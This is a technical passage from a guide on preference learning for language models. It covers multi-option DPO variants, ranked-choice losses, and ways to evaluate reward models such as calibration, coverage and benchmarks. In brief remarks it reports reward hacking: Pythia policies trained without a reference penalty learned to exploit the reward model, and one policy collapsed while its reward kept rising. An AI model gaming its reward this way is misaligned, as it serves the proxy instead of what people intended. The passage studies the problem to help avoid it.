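| Options that a filter or a timeout removed, with the reason | Telling what people saw from what the team planned to show |

The set of options planned for a record is a bad substitute for the set that was shown. Suppose the model that writes answer A in the basil example times out in half of the records, so A is missing from them, but the analyst assumes that everybody saw all three answers. A then wins 34% of the records and B wins 54%, so the analyst estimates that B's reward is 0.44 higher than A's, when it is actually 1 lower.

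The program that picks the options should log their selection probabilities when it picks them, because retraining changes the recommender and it may be impossible to rerun the earlier version. The program should also shuffle the order of the options and mark the sessions in which it chose them at random.

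## Training a policy directly on multi-option choices

A team with correctly recorded choice sets can also train its policy on them without first fitting a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues introduced this method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), for pairs of options. The same derivation works for choice sets of any size.

It rearranges the formula for the best policy under a divergence penalty, $\pi^*(y \mid x) = \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta} / Z(x)$, to give the reward:

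$$r(x, y) = s(x, y) + \beta \log Z(x), \qquad s(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} .$$

The score $s$ is a scaled log-ratio of policy to reference model. The second term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the multinomial logit like any other per-prompt shift:

$$P(i \mid C) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in C} e^{s_j}} .$$

The cancellation makes the method practical, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible text. Training puts the current policy in place of $\pi^*$ and maximises the usual likelihood. The PyTorch program for the multinomial logit needs only a new definition of the reward:

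```python
# logp, ref_logp: log-probability of each whole answer
# under the policy and under the reference model
reward = beta * (logp - ref_logp)
```

With $c$ for the chosen option, the gradient of one record's log-likelihood is

$$\beta \sum_{i \in C} \big(\mathbf{1}[i = c] - P(i \mid C)\big)\, \nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x) .$$

At the start, the policy equals the reference model and every score is zero. If a person picks A from three answers, the first update pushes up the log-probability of A with weight $2\beta/3$ and pushes down those of B and C with weight $\beta/3$ each. The final policy can be far from the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the better answer by $e^{10}$, about 22,000.

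The loss depends only on the ratios between the probabilities of the answers shown, so it doesn't constrain their total probability. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the example of a reference model that assigns a probability of 40% to A and 30% each to B and C. A person compares A with B and prefers B. A policy with probabilities of 28%, 42% and 30% has the same loss as one with 10%, 15% and 75%, but the second mostly produces C, which nobody has judged. The paper proposes encouraging the policy to keep the total probability of A and B constant.

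### "None of these" needs a term for each prompt

The constant cancels only if every option is an answer that the policy could write. "None of these" is not one, so it has no log-ratio. If its reward is 0 and $b(x)$ stands for the constant $\beta \log Z(x)$, the probabilities become

$$P(i \mid C) = \frac{e^{s_i + b(x)}}{1 + e^{b(x)} \sum_{j \in C} e^{s_j}}, \qquad P(\text{none} \mid C) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{b(x)} \sum_{j \in C} e^{s_j}} .$$

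Here $b(x)$ is high when the reference model's answers are good and low when people set a high bar for answers to the prompt. Rho and Lee call this bar the rejection threshold.

Suppose the three basil answers are the only possible ones, the reference model gives each a probability of 1/3, and $\beta = 1$. Then $e^{s_i} = 3\pi_i$, so the three terms always add to 3. Without $b(x)$, the model would predict that people reject all three answers 25% of the time, whatever the policy. With rewards of 2, 1 and −0.5, the correct rejection rate is 8.5%, which requires $b(x) = 1.27$. If every reward were 4 lower, the correct rate would be 84%. A real policy can write many other texts, so training without $b(x)$ could fit a high rejection rate by moving probability from the rejected answers to texts that nobody has seen.

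The simplest solution is a small extra output that reads the prompt and estimates $b(x)$. The program adds it to every reward before it adds the "none" column:

```python
# b: one number per record, computed from the prompt alone
reward = reward + b[:, None]
```

In forced-choice records $b(x)$ still cancels, so they have no direct effect on it.

In *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) learn such a term from ratings of single answers, such as a thumbs up or down. Their loss is the squared difference between the rating and $s(x, y) + b(x)$. They prove that this loss has only one joint optimum, the correct policy and the correct $b$, if the data can include exactly the answers that the reference model can produce. In their tests, the method clearly outperformed KTO, an earlier method for single ratings that assumes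 the same constant for every prompt in a batch. The two methods also have different loss functions, so the constant may not explain all of the improvement.

Computing $Z(x)$ from samples is much harder than learning it. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, calculate that with normally distributed rewards and $\beta = 0.1$, a usable estimate would take about $10^{40}$ answers per prompt. They avoid the problem by replacing each reward with the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher. These shares are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so $Z = \beta(e^{1/\beta} - 1)$ for every prompt. However, this method can't replace a "none" button, because it requires a score for each answer and still gives the best of many terrible answers a reward close to 1.

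### Ranked choice preference optimisation

Yuxuan Tang and Yifan Feng generalise DPO in *Beyond Pairwise* (ICLR 2026). Their framework, ranked choice preference optimisation, works with any choice model that depends on the options only through their rewards and has a manageable likelihood. The analyst writes the probability of the recorded answer, replaces each reward with the score $s$, and trains the policy by maximum likelihood.

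If people pick a single best answer and the choice model is the multinomial logit, the loss is the one derived above. *STAIF* (2026) uses this loss to train models to follow complex instructions. If people rank their top $k$ answers, the loss is the negative Plackett-Luce log-likelihood, with scores in place of rewards. *Mult-DPO* (2026), a method for recommender systems, starts from the version of this likelihood in which people pick several favourites without ranking them.

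Ranking a second answer reverses the direction of the runner-up's first update. With a set of five answers, a record of only the best one pushes the runner-up down with weight $0.2\beta$, the same as the other losing answers. A record of the top two pushes it up with weight $0.55\beta$, because the runner-up is passed over in the first choice but picked in the second.

Tang and Feng point out that the set size can vary between prompts, so a team can collect more answers where it needs finer distinctions. But each run in their experiments used a single set size, so they did not test mixed sizes.

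### A choice model that uses only rank

The framework also works with choice models in which the size of the reward gaps doesn't matter. Feng and Tang (2022), in *On A Mallows-type Model For (Ranked) Choices*, assume that people's rankings scatter around a central ranking. A ranking's probability is proportional to $\phi^d$, where $d$ is its distance from the central ranking and $\phi$ is between 0 and 1. A small $\phi$ means people mostly agree.

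With most distances, the resulting choice probabilities are hard to compute. The reverse major index (RMJ) makes them simple. It checks each pair of neighbouring places in a ranking of $n$ options, and if the options in places $i$ and $i + 1$ are in the wrong order, it adds $n - i$ to the distance. Mistakes near the top therefore cost more. Under this Mallows-RMJ model, a person chooses option $i$ from a set of $J$ with probability

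$$P(i \mid C) = \frac{\phi^{d_i}}{1 + \phi + \dots + \phi^{J-1}},$$

where $d_i$ is the number of options in the set that the central ranking places above $i$. The table compares it with the multinomial logit for the basil answers, with $\phi = 0.5$ and a central ranking of A, B, C.

| Model and set shown | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mallows-RMJ: A, B, C | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 |
| Mallows-RMJ: A, C | 0.667 | not shown | 0.333 |
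| Logit: A, B, C | 0.690 | 0.254 | 0.057 |
| Logit: A, C | 0.924 | not shown | 0.076 |

Under Mallows-RMJ, the odds of choosing A over C are 4 to 1 when B is shown and 2 to 1 when it isn't, so the model departs from IIA. But near-duplicates still take share from other answers. If people see only A and B, B gets 33% of the choices. Adding a paraphrase of A that ranks just below A cuts B's share to 14%, although people who see the two versions as the same answer would still choose B 33% of the time. A logit with the same pairwise odds would predict 20%, which is closer to 33%. The reversal also remains. When 60% of people like type 1 and the set has two type 1 answers and one type 2 answer, the most likely central ranking puts type 2 first.

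To train a policy, Tang and Feng rank the answers by their scores. Maximum likelihood then minimises the number of answers that score above the chosen one, weighted by $-\log \phi(x)$. This count has no useful gradient, so they replace it with a smooth version that uses the logistic function $\sigma$:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \phi(x) \sum_{i \in C,\, i \neq c} \sigma(s_i - s_c) .$$

They infer $\phi(x)$ from how uncertain the language model is about each next word, rather than estimating it from the choices. That uncertainty may be only weakly related to how much people disagree.

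The smooth loss is no longer the exact likelihood of the Mallows-RMJ model, and its gradient is much smaller than the logit's when the policy is confidently wrong. Suppose the rejected answer in a pair scores 3 higher than the chosen one. The logit gradient with respect to the score gap is 0.95, close to its maximum, while the smooth Mallows gradient is only 0.045 before weighting. The small gradient limits the damage from wrong labels but also makes a confidently wrong policy harder to correct.

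### Results on Llama-3-8B

For their main experiment, Tang and Feng had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write five answers to each of about 64,000 prompts. A reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored the answers, and all the choices came from its ranking rather than from people. Ordinary DPO trained on the best answer against the worst. The all-pairs version trained on the seven pairs implied by which answers ranked first and second.

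The table gives win rates in per cent against answers from older GPT-4 models. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, and its length-controlled score corrects for judges' tendency to prefer longer answers. Arena-Hard has 500 technical problems. GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers in every column except the last.

| Training | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-5-mini |
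|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 24.4 | 23.6 | 20.9 |
| Ordinary DPO | 41.2 | 40.2 | 32.6 | 25.9 |
| DPO on all pairs | 33.0 | 38.5 | 29.6 | not reported |
| SimPO, pairs | 44.2 | 38.8 | 33.5 | 27.2 |
| Mallows-RMJ, pairs | 39.3 | 48.7 | 36.5 | 27.4 |
| Logit, best of five | 41.3 | 48.1 | 35.6 | 25.1 |
| Mallows-RMJ, top two of five | 42.0 | 53.0 | 37.2 | 25.8 |

The paper emphasizes that top-two Mallows beats IPO, an older method with a squared loss, by 19.5 points on the raw AlpacaEval score and 4.0 on the length-controlled score. This comparison excludes DPO and SimPO, which the paper counts as special cases of its framework. Top-two Mallows beats ordinary DPO by 12.8 points on the raw score but only 0.7 on the length-controlled score, so longer answers probably explain much of the raw gain. The single-best logit gains 7.8 points on the raw score and almost nothing on the length-controlled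 score.

SimPO has the highest length-controlled score. Çağatan and Akgün (2025) explain in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* that SimPO drops the reference model and uses $\tfrac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi(y \mid x)$ as the reward, where $|y|$ is the answer's length. It also requires the chosen answer's reward to exceed the rejected answer's by a fixed margin. The ranked choice framework could use this reward with larger sets of answers, but Tang and Feng tested only the DPO reward on such sets.

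The results also depend on the judge. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, neither multi-option method in the table beats ordinary DPO, and the 95% intervals extend about 1.5 points either way. Results on other base models are mixed. On Gemma-2-9B, ordinary DPO has a higher length-controlled score than top-two Mallows, 58.0 against 55.6. On Mistral-7B, top-two Mallows scores higher, 29.6 against 23.3, but the two are level on Arena-Hard.

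Much of the gain on Llama also comes from the loss function rather than the larger sets. The pairwise Mallows method used the same pairs as DPO, yet it accounts for 8.5 points of the 12.8-point gain in raw score.

Training on all pairs produced the worst of the trained models on most measures and took 11.5 hours, compared with 3.5 for the multi-option methods and 1.5 for ordinary DPO. The poor result may come from overfitting, which also affected the first InstructGPT reward model, because each text appears in several pairs. The result is therefore weak evidence against splitting choices into pairs in general.

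Tang and Feng also varied the set size and the number of ranked places, using the Mallows loss throughout.

| Set size | Places ranked | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 39.3 | 48.7 | 36.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 40.3 | 50.5 | 36.3 |
| 3 | 2 | 39.6 | 49.7 | 36.9 |
| 5 | 1 | 39.2 | 51.2 | 36.3 |
| 5 | 2 | 42.0 | 53.0 | 37.2 |
| 5 | 3 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 37.7 |
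| 5 | 4 | 39.9 | 51.1 | 37.4 |

They recommend using a moderately small set of options and ranking only a few places. The results fit this advice but support it only weakly, because the raw scores have standard errors of about 1.7 points and the Arena-Hard intervals all overlap. Training took longer with larger sets but not with more ranked places.

In these benchmark tests, the preferred answer was always the one the reward model scored highest, and no person chose or judged answers. The labels therefore had neither the random noise that the logit assumes nor the errors people might make when tired from ranking five answers. A team that already has such a reward model may do better to use its scores directly. When Matrenok and colleagues did so, their policies had less length bias than those trained with DPO or SimPO on preferences derived from the scores. On LeetCode programming problems,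 their method passed 32.7% of test cases on average, compared with 30.2% for DPO.

### When to fit a separate reward model

Direct training can match reinforcement learning when the recorded choices suit the task. Rafailov and colleagues trained one policy with DPO and another with reinforcement learning to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred the DPO policy's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the other policy. On news articles, which neither policy had been trained on, the figures were 36% and 26%. These experiments used choices between two options and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

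A separate reward model is the better choice when the records cover only a narrow range of answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) cites a theorem that DPO needs data covering the answers of every candidate policy, while online reinforcement learning needs data covering only the best policy's answers. In reinforcement learning, the reward model can still give a low score to a bad answer missing from the records, if it is accurate on unfamiliar answers.

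A team also needs a reward model if it wants to use the scores for other purposes, such as accepting answers above a fixed threshold. The DPO score measures how much training raised an answer's probability. If the reference model writes an excellent answer 90% of the time, its score can't exceed $\beta \log(1/0.9)$, or about $0.11\beta$. A mediocre answer to another prompt, which the reference model writes 1% of the time, could score up to about $4.6\beta$. *Poolwise* (2026) studies this kind of problem by pooling answers to many prompts and keeping the 30% with the highest scores. An explicit reward model fitted with a "none" option avoids this problem.

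Explicit rewards are also easier to work with when annotators fall into several types, since the team can average the types' rewards before training one policy. Both approaches can use the same likelihood, in which case near-duplicate options cause the same error in both, so near-duplicates are not a reason to prefer either one.

A team that switches from SimPO to reinforcement learning should add a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Çağatan and Akgün derive SimPO from an objective that has a bonus for varied output instead of this penalty. When they used reinforcement learning on that objective with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, every version learned to exploit the reward model and failed to beat the model it started from. Training with a reference penalty stayed stable, even at a learning rate at least ten times higher.

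## Checking a fitted reward model

A separate reward model can be tested before any policy trains on it, but the usual scores depend on how many options people saw. Random guessing costs $\log J$ on a set of $J$ options, and it is right half the time on pairs but only a quarter of the time on sets of four. To compare set sizes, divide the average held-out loss $L_J$ on sets of $J$ options by the cost of guessing:

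$$\text{gain}_J = 1 - \frac{L_J}{\log J} .$$

A loss of 0.9 on sets of four is a better result than a loss of 0.6 on pairs, because it is a 35% improvement on guessing and the other is only 13%. If people could also answer "none of these", that answer counts as one of the $J$ options.

Even a model with exactly the right rewards can't reach 100% accuracy, because people's choices are noisy. The highest accuracy it can reach depends on the number of options. The table shows how such a model would score on the three basil answers.

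| | The three pairs, on average | All three together |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| Improvement on guessing | 36% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 82% | 69% |

Lower accuracy on larger sets is therefore not a fault in itself. It is more useful to compare the model's actual loss with the loss its own probabilities imply, which is $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$ for each record. If the probabilities are right, the two should match on average. Suppose a model makes all the basil rewards twice as large as they should be. Its accuracy on the set of three is still 69%, but its implied loss is 0.40 and its actual loss is 0.92.

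```python
# reward, shown and choice as before, for held-out records
logp = torch.log_softmax(reward, dim=1)
actual = -logp.gather(1, choice[:, None]).squeeze(1)
implied = -(logp.exp() * logp.masked_fill(~shown, 0.0)).sum(dim=1)
```

### Four checks on held-out records

When a team sets records aside for testing, it should keep all the records for a prompt together. Otherwise the network may score well because it has already seen the answers in training. The checks below are ordered from least to most effort.

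| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Likelihood by set size | The actual loss is well above the implied loss for some sizes |
| Calibration of predicted choice shares | Options with a predicted share of 80% win much more or less often than that |
| Accuracy by annotator and by source of the options | The model does little better than guessing for some people, or misjudges how often one source wins |
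| Stability when records are resampled | The top answer in a set changes from one refit to the next |

If the first check fails, the analyst can use held-out records to fit one multiplier for all the rewards at each set size. A multiplier below 1 means the estimated gaps between rewards are too large. For the model with doubled rewards, the multiplier would be 0.5, and applying it would correct the probabilities without changing any ranking. If the multipliers differ between set sizes, tests of IIA can help explain why.

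For the second check, the analyst takes every option in every held-out record, groups the options by predicted share, and compares each group's average prediction with how often its options won. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for measuring uncertainty in reward models, summarises the differences as the expected calibration error,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\, \big|\text{observed share}_m - \text{predicted share}_m\big| ,$$

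where group $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $n$ predictions. The doubled basil rewards predict shares of 0.876, 0.119 and 0.006, compared with true shares of 0.690, 0.254 and 0.057. With each answer in its own group, the error is 0.12.

A model can have a low calibration error and still be useless. If it gives every answer the same reward, it predicts a share of $1/J$ for each option in a set of $J$, which is how often the options win on average. Its calibration error is therefore zero for every set size, even though it predicts no better than guessing. Pooling can also hide errors that cancel. If a model predicts 30% for certain answers to cooking and programming prompts, but the cooking answers win 20% of the time and the programming answers 40%, the pooled figure may look perfect. The check is therefore worth repeating by topic.

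Calibration on pairs does not guarantee calibration on larger sets. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) prove that a model with calibrated probabilities for full rankings is also calibrated for pairs and for top-$k$ answers, but the reverse is false. Neither pairwise nor top-$k$ calibration implies the other. When they tested reward models on a public benchmark, calibration correlated closely but not perfectly with accuracy. Benchmarks of this kind mark one answer as correct, so calibration on them shows whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right, which may differ from how often people would choose each answer.

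The third check should account for some choices being harder to predict than others. For each source, such as one language model, the analyst compares the number of wins with the sum of the predicted probabilities. Suppose answers from one source appear in 1,000 pairs, the reward model gives each a 35% chance of winning, and they win 300 times. The shortfall of 50 wins is 3.3 standard deviations, so the reward model overrates that source. For an annotator with low accuracy, the analyst can fit a separate multiplier on the reward model's scores. A value near zero suggests careless choices or unrelated tastes, while a clearly negative value means the person tends to prefer answers the reward model scores low.

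The fourth check is to refit the model on resampled data. Records that share a prompt or an annotator are not independent, so the analyst should draw whole prompts with replacement in one round of refits and whole annotators in another. Adding the two variances and subtracting the variance from resampling single records gives an estimate that accounts for both kinds of dependence. For a large network, freezing the language model and refitting several small output layers takes less compute. The analyst should measure how much the reward differences between answers to the same prompt vary across refits, since each refit may set the zero point of the reward differently.

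*RewardUQ* also counts how often a model is both confident and wrong, where "confident" means the uncertainty intervals of the two rewards do not overlap. In its comparison of methods, the network's size and starting model mattered most.

### Standard errors

For a linear reward, or a network with only its last layer trained, standard errors come from the information matrix, which is minus the Hessian of the log-likelihood. With $\phi_i$ for the features of option $i$ and $\bar\phi_k = \sum_{i \in C_k} p_i \phi_i$ for their predicted average in record $k$,

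$$I = \sum_k \sum_{i \in C_k} p_i\, (\phi_i - \bar\phi_k)(\phi_i - \bar\phi_k)^\top .$$

The standard error of the reward gap between two answers whose features differ by $d$ is $\sqrt{d^\top I^{-1} d}$. This formula assumes that the choice model is right and that the records are independent. The robust version is the same sandwich as for split rankings, with the gradients added up over larger groups of records:

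$$V = I^{-1} \Big( \sum_g s_g s_g^\top \Big) I^{-1}, \qquad s_g = \sum_{k \in g} (\phi_{c_k} - \bar\phi_k),$$

where each group $g$ contains all the records from one annotator or for one prompt.

Suppose A beats B in 73 of 100 comparisons. The estimated gap is 0.99, the ordinary standard error is 0.23, and the 95% interval runs from 0.55 to 1.44. If 20 people made five comparisons each, and the prediction errors for the same person have a correlation of 0.3, the robust standard error is about 0.33 and the interval runs from 0.34 to 1.65. The robust standard error is unreliable with only a handful of annotators. It corrects only the width of the interval, so the interval can still be in the wrong place if the choice model is wrong.

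*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) derives confidence intervals for a reward when the model also has parameters for how annotators differ. The intervals are wider than those for a model that treats all annotators alike, because some of the data goes into estimating the extra parameters.

### Coverage and greedy policies

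A reward model can pass every held-out check and still fail when a policy uses it, because held-out records contain the same kinds of answers as the training data. Coverage is how well the recorded comparisons determine the rewards of the answers a policy might give.

Zhu and colleagues construct an example in which poor coverage leads a greedy policy, which always gives the answer with the highest estimated reward, to choose the wrong answer. The example has one prompt with four possible answers, and an answer's true reward is $-1$ times its first feature plus 0.1 times its second.

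| Answer | Features | True reward | Comparisons it appears in |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | (1, 1) | −0.9 | $n - 1$ |
| $a_2$ | (1, 0) | −1.0 | $n$ |
| $a_3$ | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| $a_4$ | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0 |

The $n - 1$ comparisons of $a_1$ with $a_2$ determine the weight of the second feature. Only the one comparison of $a_2$ with $a_3$ gives information about the first feature. With probability 0.27, $a_2$ wins that comparison and maximum likelihood gives the first feature a positive weight. As a result, the greedy policy picks $a_1$ or $a_2$, both of which are at least 1 worse than the best answer, $a_4$. The expected shortfall is therefore about 0.27 for large $n$, and the theorem guarantees that it is at least 0.1 however large $n$ is.

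The failure depends on the rare comparison staying rare. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu and colleagues restate the standard result that maximum likelihood finds the true rewards if each comparison keeps a fixed share of a growing dataset. They argue that the failure case resembles settings where the model has about as many parameters as the dataset has records, and coverage is uneven. Preference data for language models often fit this description because new prompts keep bringing in new kinds of answers.

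Their remedy in the 2023 paper is a pessimistic estimate, which lowers a policy's estimated reward by an amount that depends on how uncertain it is. Write $\bar\phi_\pi$ for the average features of the policy's answers, $v$ for the features of a reference answer, and $\Sigma$ for the average of $dd^\top$ over the recorded pairs, where $d$ is the difference in features. The policy then maximises

$$\hat J(\pi) = (\bar\phi_\pi - v)^\top \hat\theta - f \sqrt{(\bar\phi_\pi - v)^\top (\Sigma + \lambda I_d)^{-1} (\bar\phi_\pi - v)} .$$

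$I_d$ is the identity matrix, $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse finite, and $f$ sets the width of the confidence region and shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. If one answer beats the reference by an estimated 1.0 with a standard error of 0.2, and another beats it by 2.0 with a standard error of 1.5, subtracting one standard error from each leaves 0.8 and 0.5, so the first answer ranks higher.

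With $a_3$ as the reference, the penalty on $a_4$ shrinks as $n$ grows, while the penalties on $a_1$ and $a_2$ do not. This happens because $a_4$, although nobody saw it, differs from $a_3$ only in the second feature, which the data measure well. Counting how often each answer appears would suggest the opposite.

The guarantee for the pessimistic policy requires that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry or Plackett-Luce model and that the reward be linear in fixed, bounded features. The data must also cover the difference between the best policy's average features and a reference, for which Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data. If the data don't cover this difference, the guarantee still holds relative to any policy they do cover.

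The method is hard to apply to a full neural network. For nonlinear rewards, the error bound that Zhu and colleagues prove includes a term that does not vanish with more data. They see the usual penalty for moving away from the original policy as an approximate form of pessimism. A team can still compute standard errors from the last layer and compare those for the trained policy's answers with those for held-out answers. If the standard errors are much larger for the policy's answers, the team should collect new choices among those answers.

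### Benchmarks that ask for the best of several answers

Public benchmarks let a team compare its reward model with others on the same questions. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real chatbot users. In five of the six domains, the reward model scores one correct answer and three incorrect ones, and it gets credit only if the correct answer scores highest. The last column shows the results of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest overall score in the paper.

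| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the incorrect answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors, often subtle | 84.6 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break a rule such as "answer without the letter u" | 66.3 |
| Maths | 183 | Wrong results | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | They comply with a request that calls for a refusal | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | They drift off the question | 98.4 |
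| Ties | 102 | Wrong, though the question has many correct answers | 81.2 |

A typical ties question asks for a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score every correct colour above every incorrect one, and the gap in score between correct and incorrect colours should be larger than the spread among the correct ones.

Skywork's overall score is 84.1. This is the unweighted average of its scores in the six domains, so the 102 prompts in the ties domain count as much as the 495 in the focus domain. Sampling error alone gives the average a standard error of about 1.1 points. The score is still the highest among the conventional reward models that *Skill-RM* (2026) compares. According to *PoEM* (2026), smaller models from the same family, trained on the same preference data, score between 61 and 76.

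Average scores can hide large differences between domains. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a judge that follows learned criteria. In the paper's tests, the judge scores 81.9 on precise instruction following, compared with 64.1 for Skywork, but only 72.4 on safety, compared with 96.7 for Skywork.

Some papers convert the benchmark into pairs, which makes the scores much higher. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 88.5% for RRM-32B on pairs, while *Skill-RM* lists the same model at 70.1 on the original benchmark. If a model scores the right answer above each of three wrong answers 88.5% of the time and its errors are independent, it scores the right answer above all three 69% of the time.

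Benchmark scores predict the results of best-of-N sampling fairly well in some settings. Malik and colleagues had one language model write 16 answers to each prompt from seven other tests, and used each of 113 reward models to pick the best answer. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks. The reward models varied widely in quality, which tends to raise a correlation, so this result is weaker evidence that benchmark scores help in choosing between two good reward models.

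Scores are a much weaker guide to the quality of trained policies. Malik and colleagues also trained policies with 17 of the reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Very low benchmark scores were somewhat predictive of poor results, but suitable reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similar policies. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when their training prompts differed, even if the reward model had a high score. Malik and colleagues therefore advise teams to apply the training recipe of a top reward model to their own base model, instead of using the published model directly.

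In a more extreme case, Lai and colleagues compared RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, two generative reward models, which write an explanation before choosing an answer. Their accuracy on the pairs was almost the same, at 88.5% and 87.9%. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even though its reward kept rising. Gemini 3 Pro judged the explanation unsound for 36.7% of RRM-32B's correct choices and 20.1% of Qwen3-14B's. Two models are too few to show that unsound explanations caused the collapse, and this check can't be used on an ordinary reward model, which gives no explanation.

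Other results from 2026 also suggest that benchmark scores are a poor guide to how well a reward model works in use. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, compared its ranking of reward models with their rankings in use. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-N sampling and 0.37 for PPO, and two other personalised benchmarks did worse. For models that judge text about images, *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) found that benchmark accuracy did not predict gains in best-of-N sampling. The gains depended on the pool of candidate answers. On hard questions where the generator was often confidently wrong, the scorer with the lower benchmark accuracy picked better answers by 3.6 percentage points. A team should therefore run its own best-of-N trial on candidates from the policy it plans to train, and have people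 choose between the selected answers and random ones.
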